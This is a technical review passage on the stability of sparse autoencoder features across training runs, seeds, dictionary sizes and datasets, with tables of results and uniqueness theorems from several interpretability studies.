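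Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a similar effect in archetypal SAEs, which build each atom as a weighted average of representative data points. Earlier work had reported that these models were unusually stable, but every run had started from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same fixed starting dictionary. On the language model Pythia-160M, the average distance between matched atoms (1 minus the cosine) fell from 0.20 to 0.11, below the 0.17 for archetypal SAEs. When they instead started each archetypal run from different random weights, the runs converged more slowly than TopK runs. After 50 million tokens, the distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

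They therefore distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features. They recommend measuring the distance between runs throughout training, because runs that are close from the start can agree at the end without having moved towards each other. By this standard, comparing the Ordered SAE across seeds is a real test of whether the data determine its features, and the results support this for its early units but not for its late ones.

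Ordinary SAEs can have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while the atoms are still close to their random starting directions. When they forced every atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction, the share of variance explained fell by only about 6% relative to normal training. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well even when its atoms largely reflect the random seed.

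## How much do sparse features differ between training runs?

Matching the units of two sparse autoencoders removes differences in order and scale, so any remaining differences are in the features themselves. The apparent size of these differences depends on the measure used.

### Measures of agreement

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching efficiently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, then average the absolute cosine over all matched pairs. If both dictionaries have $K$ atoms of length 1, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings, their measure is

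$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr| .$$

The average cosine between matched atoms doesn't show how agreement is distributed. The average is 0.65 if half the atoms match perfectly and the others have a cosine of 0.3, but also if every atom is about 49 degrees from its match. With a cut-off of 0.7, half the atoms count as recurring in the first case and none in the second.

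Other studies therefore report the share of units above a cut-off. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder vectors and the atoms separately, and call a unit shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two units with the same atom but different encoder vectors fail this strict test. Gerasimov and colleagues instead look up the nearest atom in the other dictionary, so several units can have the same counterpart. This makes little difference in practice, since the sets of features matched by their method and by the Hungarian algorithm overlapped by 98%.

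A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance for the activations of a language model. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of only about 0.15 with a given atom. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one of two trained dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of atoms across the two dictionaries reached 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is much closer to chance in small synthetic tests, because in eight dimensions the nearest of just 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine just under 0.7.

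Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes. They pair units across runs by matching the dictionary atoms, then measure how much the supports overlap. For each input, they divide the number of units active in both runs by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active units and 20 of them coincide, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. An overlap of 0.5 would mean that about 27 of the 40 coincide. Units active on nearly every input raise the overlap regardless of how well the other units match.

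### Features found in only one run

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. By the strict criterion, 42% of the units were shared. The units fell into two groups by similarity, those with a close counterpart in the other SAE and "orphans", whose matched partners were largely unrelated to them. For an SAE with 131,000 units on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

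Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the units in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that goes to zero. This suggests that the runs are not just finding different parts of one common pool of features, which a few more runs would complete.

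Some orphans were meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each unit and tested how well the explanation predicted where the unit was active. Units that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. The explanation of one orphan, which responded to articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91 out of 1. Its matched partner in the second SAE, at a similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words, so a researcher with only that SAE would have missed the legal-language feature.

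Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local optima. But different feature sets can also have the same lowest loss, as in the colours and shapes example, and counting the units that runs share doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

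Some of the disagreement between runs probably comes from mixing within small groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a unit for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. All the runs shared the plane but represented it with different units.

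### Evidence for high consistency

Song and colleagues argue that such results have made researchers too pessimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 units, 500 million tokens and three seeds for each setting. They also trained SAEs with 65,536 units on Gemma 2 2B, with two seeds. The table gives the average cosine between matched atoms for six of the types. (A gated SAE decides separately whether a unit is active and how strongly, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each unit.)

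| Type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Nesting did not make the features more consistent here. On both models, the Matryoshka version of BatchTopK scored well below the ordinary one.

Matched features with higher cosines were also closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in each pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7. Agreement was higher for features that are active more often, rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

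Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It relies on a round-trip property: the encoder must exactly recover any code with at most $k$ active units from the input built from that code. This implies the spark condition, because the encoder can't return two different codes for the same input. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then implies that exact reconstruction and enough data determine the dictionary. But an ordinary TopK SAE can't have the round-trip property if $k$ is at least 2 and there are more units than input dimensions. The encoder can return the right value for unit $i$ regardless of the value of unit $j$ only if the encoder weights of unit $i$ are perpendicular to atom $j$. This would have to hold for every pair of units, which would make all the atoms linearly independent. That is impossible when they outnumber the input dimensions.

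The spark condition itself is not in doubt, but the proof doesn't explain why real TopK SAEs agree as much as they do.

Synthetic tests give more direct support. With 16 true features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, TopK SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and about the same between runs. ReLU SAEs averaged 0.63 with the true features, roughly what an unrelated dictionary would score in so few dimensions.

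Agreement fell when the number of units didn't match the number of features. With 160 units for 80 features, the average cosine was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between runs. The first average covers only the 80 units that best match the true features, while the second covers all 160, including spare units that each run used differently. With 80 units for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the averages were 0.74 with the true features and 0.62 between runs. The 0.74 is not far above chance, because the nearest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with any given unit.

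### Why the results differ

An average of 0.82 and a shared fraction of 42% disagree less than they seem to. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. Some of those pairs would fail a cut-off of 0.7, and more would fail if their encoder vectors also had to match.

But the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for units with the same counterpart in both matchings and 0.33 for the others, so their overall average must be below 0.72. It may be lower partly because it includes the encoder vectors.

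Song and colleagues also selected the setting with the highest agreement for each type of SAE. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was 20 active units, the smallest of the six values they tried. Their dictionary was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls with larger dictionaries and with more active units, so both differences should raise the agreement Song and colleagues measured. But Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training raises agreement, and they trained their SAEs on 16 times as many tokens, which makes the gap harder to explain.

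The number of active units can greatly affect how many features recur across runs. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 units on Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if both other runs had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. With 64 active units, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most units were hardly ever active, but even of the rest, only about 16% were stable.

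Stable features matched across runs in their activations as well as their atoms. With 64 or 128 active units, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 on the same text, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matching therefore paired stable features with their counterparts rather than with atoms that were merely nearby.

Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would recur. The best predictor was crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature was active. Combining six such statistics raised the 82% to 87%. More crowded atoms were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more room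 for rotation.

Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed estimates for a single setting. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, of which 64 are active at a time, and estimated how often each feature reappears across runs. The average feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and around 10% in at most 5%. In further runs with up to 10 billion training tokens, this last group shrank at first, then levelled off at about 8% of features.

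In a fairly small dictionary with few active units, most features recur between runs, but a substantial minority do not, and longer training doesn't remove all of the disagreement. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement between runs, because Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every run, so they measured only the effect of the initial weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes the runs easier to match.

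### ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned more similar features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 are consistent with this. Here, a "stable" feature is one that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and an "unstable" feature is one that reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type | Active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
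|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

At a similar number of active units, the ReLU SAE is more stable but reconstructs less well. Within each type, better reconstruction also comes with lower stability. This trade-off doesn't fully explain the difference between the types, because the ReLU SAE is still more stable when both SAEs explain the same share of the variance (second and third rows), although it then needs nearly three times as many active units.

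Song and colleagues found the reverse, with an average of 0.47 for ReLU and 0.82 for TopK on Pythia-160M. Dead units probably account for much of this gap. Many units in their ReLU SAEs were rarely or never active, and the arbitrary atoms of dead units lower the average however consistent the features in use are. Checking which units still work avoids this problem. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a unit as alive only if its encoder vector and its atom have a cosine above 0.1.

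### More training data

As training data increases, reconstruction quality levels off well before the features do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference with 5 million activations, and generally very close with 25 million. Many other standard scores did not consistently improve with more data.

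The features themselves continued to change. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. A feature has the "same counterpart" if the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and it is "shared" if both cosines also exceed 0.7.

| Training activations | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
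| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

So a BatchTopK SAE can reconstruct nearly as well as the reference while fewer than a third of its features closely match.

Even these shares may overstate how well SAEs trained from different seeds would agree. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the unit has the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of units, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. One of these two pairs had an average cosine below 0.2, so its units may have been matched only because the SAEs shared starting weights.

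It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations allow only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the smaller runs were that much shorter, longer training could explain the improvement just as well as more data.

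Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it. But they assume that training approaches the best solution, and that all the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order. The second assumption is in question here, so the theorem doesn't show whether more data would make different runs learn the same features.

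### Same atoms, different codes

Imposing an order made only the early units of an Ordered SAE more stable. Nelson and colleagues looked for other constraints that would stabilize the codes as well as the dictionary, since a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

Their proof of this last point uses a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. For $k = 2$, the atoms could be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. The input $(3,3)$ is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also $\sqrt5$ times the third plus $\sqrt5$ times the fourth. One encoder could use the first two atoms and another the last two, giving the same reconstruction with no active units in common.

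This dictionary violates the spark condition, because any three of its atoms are linearly dependent. A real SAE's dictionary spans many more than $k$ dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem.

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues require atoms that may compete with one another to be nearly perpendicular. The classical restricted isometry property demands this of every small group of atoms, which is impossible to check for thousands of them. Their approximate version covers only the combinations that occur in the data. Take two random inputs, and let $S$ be the set of units active on at least one of them. For some fixed $\delta$, every code $z$ that uses only units in $S$ must satisfy

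$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

If $S$ contains just two atoms with cosine $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$. If $S$ contains all four atoms in the example above, no $\delta$ below 1 works, because some combinations of them cancel exactly.

Suppose that two SAEs meet this condition, that both reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that the data contain sufficiently varied combinations and strengths of features. Nelson and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries, and the two sets of codes, then agree up to order and sign, within a tolerance that shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. After the paper was accepted, they formalised the main parts of the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra. While doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak,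 and they repaired the proof with a stronger assumption.

The theorem is most informative when $\epsilon$ is small, but $\epsilon$ is not yet small for real activations. On Pythia-160M, with inputs scaled to length 1, the SAEs had an average squared error between 0.15 and 0.18.

They tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding one at a time. The first allows negative codes by keeping the 40 values largest in absolute size. The second adds a penalty that pushes competing atoms apart. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that revises its code over five steps. All the SAEs had 4,096 units, and the synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. In the table, "atoms" is the average cosine between matched atoms, and "supports" is the overlap of the active units.

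| Model | Synthetic: error | Atoms | Supports | Pythia-160M: error | Atoms | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative codes | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, negative codes help partly because the true codes take both signs. An SAE with only positive values would need two units per feature, and it has only one. The remaining problem was the encoder. When Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses atoms one at a time, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91. With the five-step encoder, the overlap was nearly perfect, and it still reached 0.87 when the true atoms came in clusters instead of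 independent directions.

On Pythia-160M, allowing negative codes raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, or from about 23 of the 40 active units in common to about 31. Reconstruction became slightly worse. But on activations from the image model DINOv2, the overlap stayed at about 0.52.

The penalty also had mixed effects. It raised the overlap to 0.59 on DINOv2 but lowered it to 0.53 on Pythia-160M, even though it pushed the atoms apart there. It penalises the sum of squared cosines between competing atoms, divided by their number. On Pythia-160M this fell from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value of about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. Orthogonal matching pursuit produced more consistent codes from the new dictionaries, with an overlap of 0.47 instead of 0.40, but the SAE's own encoder did not.

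The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both real datasets but also the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training caused the low agreement. Another possible explanation is that real activations have many sparse codes of nearly equal quality, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them, so the runs differ more. The synthetic data has essentially one right code, so a better encoder brings the runs closer together.

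### Atoms built from data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, constrain the atoms instead of the codes. An unconstrained atom can point in a direction where there are no data, which the weighted averages of an archetypal SAE prevent. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Using every activation would take too many weights, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. If these are the rows of $C$, the atoms are the rows of

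$$WC + \Lambda ,$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets the atoms move slightly outside the region spanned by the centres.

With 2,000 units on DINOv2, this constraint raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. Both methods explained about 89% of the variance, so the constraint seemed to make the features stable with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy.

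But in the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so runs with the same cluster centres begin with the same atoms. Brzozowski and Chung showed with ordinary TopK SAEs that a shared starting dictionary can by itself raise the agreement between runs.

The atoms of an archetypal SAE are also much more alike, which makes a high cosine easier to achieve. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary and 142 for TopK. Stable rank is a dictionary's total squared length divided by the squared length along its strongest direction, so that direction accounts for 17% of the total for the archetypal SAE and 0.7% for TopK. The closest pair of archetypal atoms had a cosine of 0.97. Similar atoms don't explain an average of 0.93 on their own, but they make that figure hard to compare with the one for TopK.

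Another of their tests doesn't compare runs, so a shared starting point can't produce its result. They made twelve sets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a known collection of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs on an image model's activations, with one unit per object. For each object, they then found the unit that best predicted whether it was present. Across four image models, these predictions were right about 95–96% of the time for the archetypal SAEs and 81–83% for the TopK SAEs. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK result is weaker than it sounds. This is evidence that the constraint can help an SAE find the true features, at least when their number is known.

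Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs instead of adding a constraint. They pooled the atoms of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often as the starting dictionary of a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The trade-off between agreement and reconstruction is therefore not inevitable. But the further training moved some atoms towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

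## Do sparse features have a natural order from common to rare?

Most of the comparisons between training runs so far involved dictionaries of the same size, which researchers have to choose without knowing how many features a network has. The first systematic comparison of different sizes gave little support to the idea that a larger dictionary keeps the features of a smaller one and adds rarer ones. That would be ideal, because the features would then have a natural order, from common to rare, without any change to the loss.

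### Units that differ with dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of simpler ones). They developed separate methods to test completeness and atomicity.

The first method, SAE stitching, inserts single units from a larger SAE into a smaller one to see whether the reconstruction error falls. A redundant unit raises the error because it adds information the reconstruction already contains. On GPT-2, units whose cosine similarity to the nearest atom in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so Leask and colleagues used this cut-off to classify the rest. Wang and colleagues later used SAE stitching to test Ordered SAEs.

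One study trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 units. Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 units to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. When two SAEs were the same size, 94% of units had a close match, so variation between training runs can't explain most of the new units.

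The second method trains a small SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of another SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and described each of 49,152 atoms with about four of them. It split the atom of an Albert Einstein unit into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a unit's parts picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 units, so the larger dictionary seemed to contain combinations of a smaller dictionary's features.

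However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. The rest may include something specific to each feature, so the Einstein unit could contain information that its parts don't.

Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to sparsity. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, sparsity favoured one unit for each combination. They conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

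### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower units in a larger SAE replace a broad unit in a small one. This can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with one unit for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Someone looking for the broad feature would easily find both units and could combine them.

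Absorption is harder to notice because the broad unit remains but misses some cases. The main unit for words starting with S did not respond to "short", but it was otherwise a fair detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. Chanin and colleagues used a linear classifier to find the "starts with S" direction. The atom of the "short" unit had a cosine of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main unit's cosine. But on the word "short", the "short" unit was about five times as active as the main unit usually was, so it supplied about as much of the direction. Switching off the "short" unit strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the unit's atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

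Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. A smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because narrow SAEs mix correlated features instead (the hedging described earlier), so on this evidence no dictionary size gives the right units.

### A theory with fixed atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues argue that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of features. They start from a postulate, a precise version of what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. It states that every vector $f(x)$ in the network has the form

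$$f(x) = Az(x),$$

where $A$ has $M$ atoms of length 1 and the code $z(x)$ is non-negative with at most $K$ active features. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry condition described earlier, for all codes with up to $2K$ non-zero entries, so each vector has only one code with at most $K$ active features.

The uniqueness theorems discussed earlier mostly compare dictionaries with the same limit on active units. Theirs lets both the number of atoms and this limit vary. It requires the data to be rich: every set of $K$ atoms must occur together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the resulting codes. Suppose a rival dictionary reproduces every input exactly and satisfies the same kind of condition as $A$. Then:

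- It can't get by with fewer than $K$ active units, however many atoms it has.
- If it has $M$ atoms and a limit of $K$ active units, it is the true dictionary up to order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ atoms, it needs at least $2K$ active units on some input.

To prove this, suppose the rival allows at most $K'$ active units. Any $K$ true atoms span a subspace that finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover, so a single group of $K'$ rival atoms must span all of it. Hence $K' \ge K$, and any $K$ true atoms use at most $K'$ rival atoms. Any group of up to $2K$ true atoms is also linearly independent, so it uses at least as many rival atoms as it has members. If $K' < 2K$, a counting argument based on these two facts assigns a different rival atom to every true atom, so the rival has at least $M$ atoms.

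A small example that reaches the limit of $2K$ has the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with one active at a time ($K=1$). Without the third atom, the other two can still reproduce every input, but sometimes both have to be active. When the atoms are chosen at random in many dimensions, dropping some of them requires many more active units. Another of their theorems implies that an exact dictionary with 10% fewer atoms in 3,072 dimensions would need at least 309 active units.

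The theorem rules out a dictionary with one atom for each combination of colour and shape, because a blue-square atom contains blue and square in a fixed proportion. It can replace the separate blue and square atoms if their strengths are constant, as in the example, but not if they vary independently. So the disagreement with Leask and colleagues partly depends on how much feature strengths vary in real networks. Richness is also a demanding assumption, since it requires combinations that may never occur, such as a word that starts with both S and T.

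None of this proves that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues note that such a strong conclusion could even count as evidence against the postulate.

### Which atoms a small dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries probably have too few atoms, and they reconstruct their inputs only approximately. The recovery principle, the main result of Peng and colleagues, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least frequent. The total frequency of the atoms beyond the $m$-th is

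$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M .$$

Suppose a dictionary with $m$ atoms and at most $K$ active units has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

We call a feature recovered if some learned atom has a cosine with the true atom above a chosen level, such as 0.9, and the learned atom's unit detects the feature with an F1 score above the same level. The constant $C$ depends on this level, on $K$ and on the constants in the assumptions, but not on $m$ or $M$.

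The theorem assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input. For any two atoms, each must be active without the other in at least a fixed share of cases. The strengths of the active atoms must also cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with no combination of strengths too rare or too common.

To see why a learned dictionary recovers frequent atoms, consider a dictionary containing only the $m$ most frequent true atoms. Its error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so the error of the best dictionary of this size is also at most $K\,T(m)$. If $T(m)$ is small enough, a nearly optimal dictionary must reconstruct most combinations of frequent atoms accurately. For each of these combinations, $K$ learned atoms must span almost the same subspace as the true ones. The subspaces of all the combinations that contain atom $i$ intersect only in the line spanned by that atom, which isolates it. Hillar and Sommer's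 proof for exact reconstruction used the same idea.

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and there are far more than $m$ atoms. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, and the condition becomes

$$i \le \left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha} m^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 2$ this is $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to double the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. If $C$ were 1, a dictionary with 4,096 units would be guaranteed to recover 64 atoms, and one with 131,072 units would be guaranteed to recover 362. If $C$ were 10, the numbers would be 20 and 114.

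The constant in the proof is far larger, exceeding $10^{19}$ even for $K = 2$ and the most favourable values of the other quantities, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a dictionary of practical size. Peng and colleagues don't think the bound is tight. In simulations with up to 4,096 known atoms, eight active at a time, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than expected from the formula.

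A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all families after the first $m/3$, the dictionary has a separate unit for each of its three members. The theorem establishes when these units are active but not their directions, because a child's direction remains ambiguous. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified the results in Lean.

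### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

If the theory is right, many features of a small SAE should recur in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on about 90 million of these vectors, and raised the number of active units from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. They counted a direction as persistent if, in every larger SAE, one-to-one matching paired it with an atom at a cosine of at least 0.7.

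| Units | Larger SAEs compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second run of the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Almost as many features of the 32,768-unit SAE recur in both larger SAEs as in a second run of the same size, so most of the disagreement at this size seems to come from the random seed rather than the change in size. At 512 units, the change in size matters much more.

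Matching by activations instead of atoms gave somewhat lower shares, 59.7% and 66.4%, for the SAEs with 4,096 units. All these shares are far above the theorem's guarantee, which even with $C = 1$ would be 64 of 4,096 atoms in the power-law example. So the results support the general idea that features persist, but they don't test the formula.

In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units, a persistent feature was also more common than a non-persistent one in 80–92% of comparisons. This would be expected if larger dictionaries extend the same list towards rarer features. But an SAE also trains on fewer examples of rare features, so their atoms would probably vary more even without a fixed list. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, frequency predicted which features recur much less well.

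The larger SAEs had about as many common features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, when k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to a single group, used more groups, all of them became smaller. Peng and colleagues point out that the SAEs' tail grows partly because the average frequency must fall when the total number of units grows faster than the number active at a time.

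### Principal components across datasets

The theory also implies that SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. This need not hold for PCA, because its directions depend on how often features occur together. Suppose two features have perpendicular atoms and variances of 2 and 1, and their covariance is 0.7 in one dataset and −0.7 in another. The first principal directions of the two datasets then have a cosine of only 0.58, even though the atoms are the same.

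Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on the pair of collections compared, 26–59% of the SAE atoms matched at a cosine of 0.7. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, even though the researchers ignored signs when matching them.

The range is wide partly because the collections overlap. Eight of the ten pairs share at least one source dataset, and the Wikipedia collection, for example, shares about three quarters of its vectors with one of the randomly chosen collections. The low end of the range is therefore probably the better guide to how much carries over to new data.

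The comparison also puts PCA at a disadvantage because it includes all 3,072 or 4,096 components. Many of the later ones probably have nearly equal variances, so their directions would be unstable even between two samples of the same data. Comparing only the leading components would have been fairer. Still, 26% of 16,384 atoms is about 4,260, more than the number of principal components in either model.

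### Parents that come back

The most surprising prediction concerns feature splitting. If large enough dictionaries recover both parents and children, a parent that disappears as the dictionary grows should eventually return. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a family of three atoms, pet, cat and dog, where each input is a pet and either a cat or a dog:

- With one unit for the family, the best atom is a mixture of all three. It is active on every pet.
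- With two units, the best atoms are pet + cat and pet + dog. No unit is active on every pet.
- With three units, pet, cat and dog can each have their own, if two may be active at once.

If all strengths are constant, the last two dictionaries both reconstruct every input perfectly, so learning the third instead of the second doesn't reduce the reconstruction error. The third dictionary is better only if the strengths of pet and cat vary separately, which the theorem assumes.

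They looked for this pattern in word prefixes, cities and species. For each category, such as words starting with "a", they chose the single unit and threshold that detected it best on one part of the data, then tested them on the rest. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 units at every level of the three hierarchies. The table shows the share of words with each longer prefix that activated the unit they selected for "a" in the Gemini SAEs.

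| Units | Active units | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 units, separate units had replaced the general unit on most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and these units' atoms contained some of the "a" direction. The general unit reappeared in the largest SAE.

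But the number of active units had also risen, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active units as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active units. So the parent's return is not clear evidence of an effect of size, though it still shows that a large dictionary can contain both parents and children.

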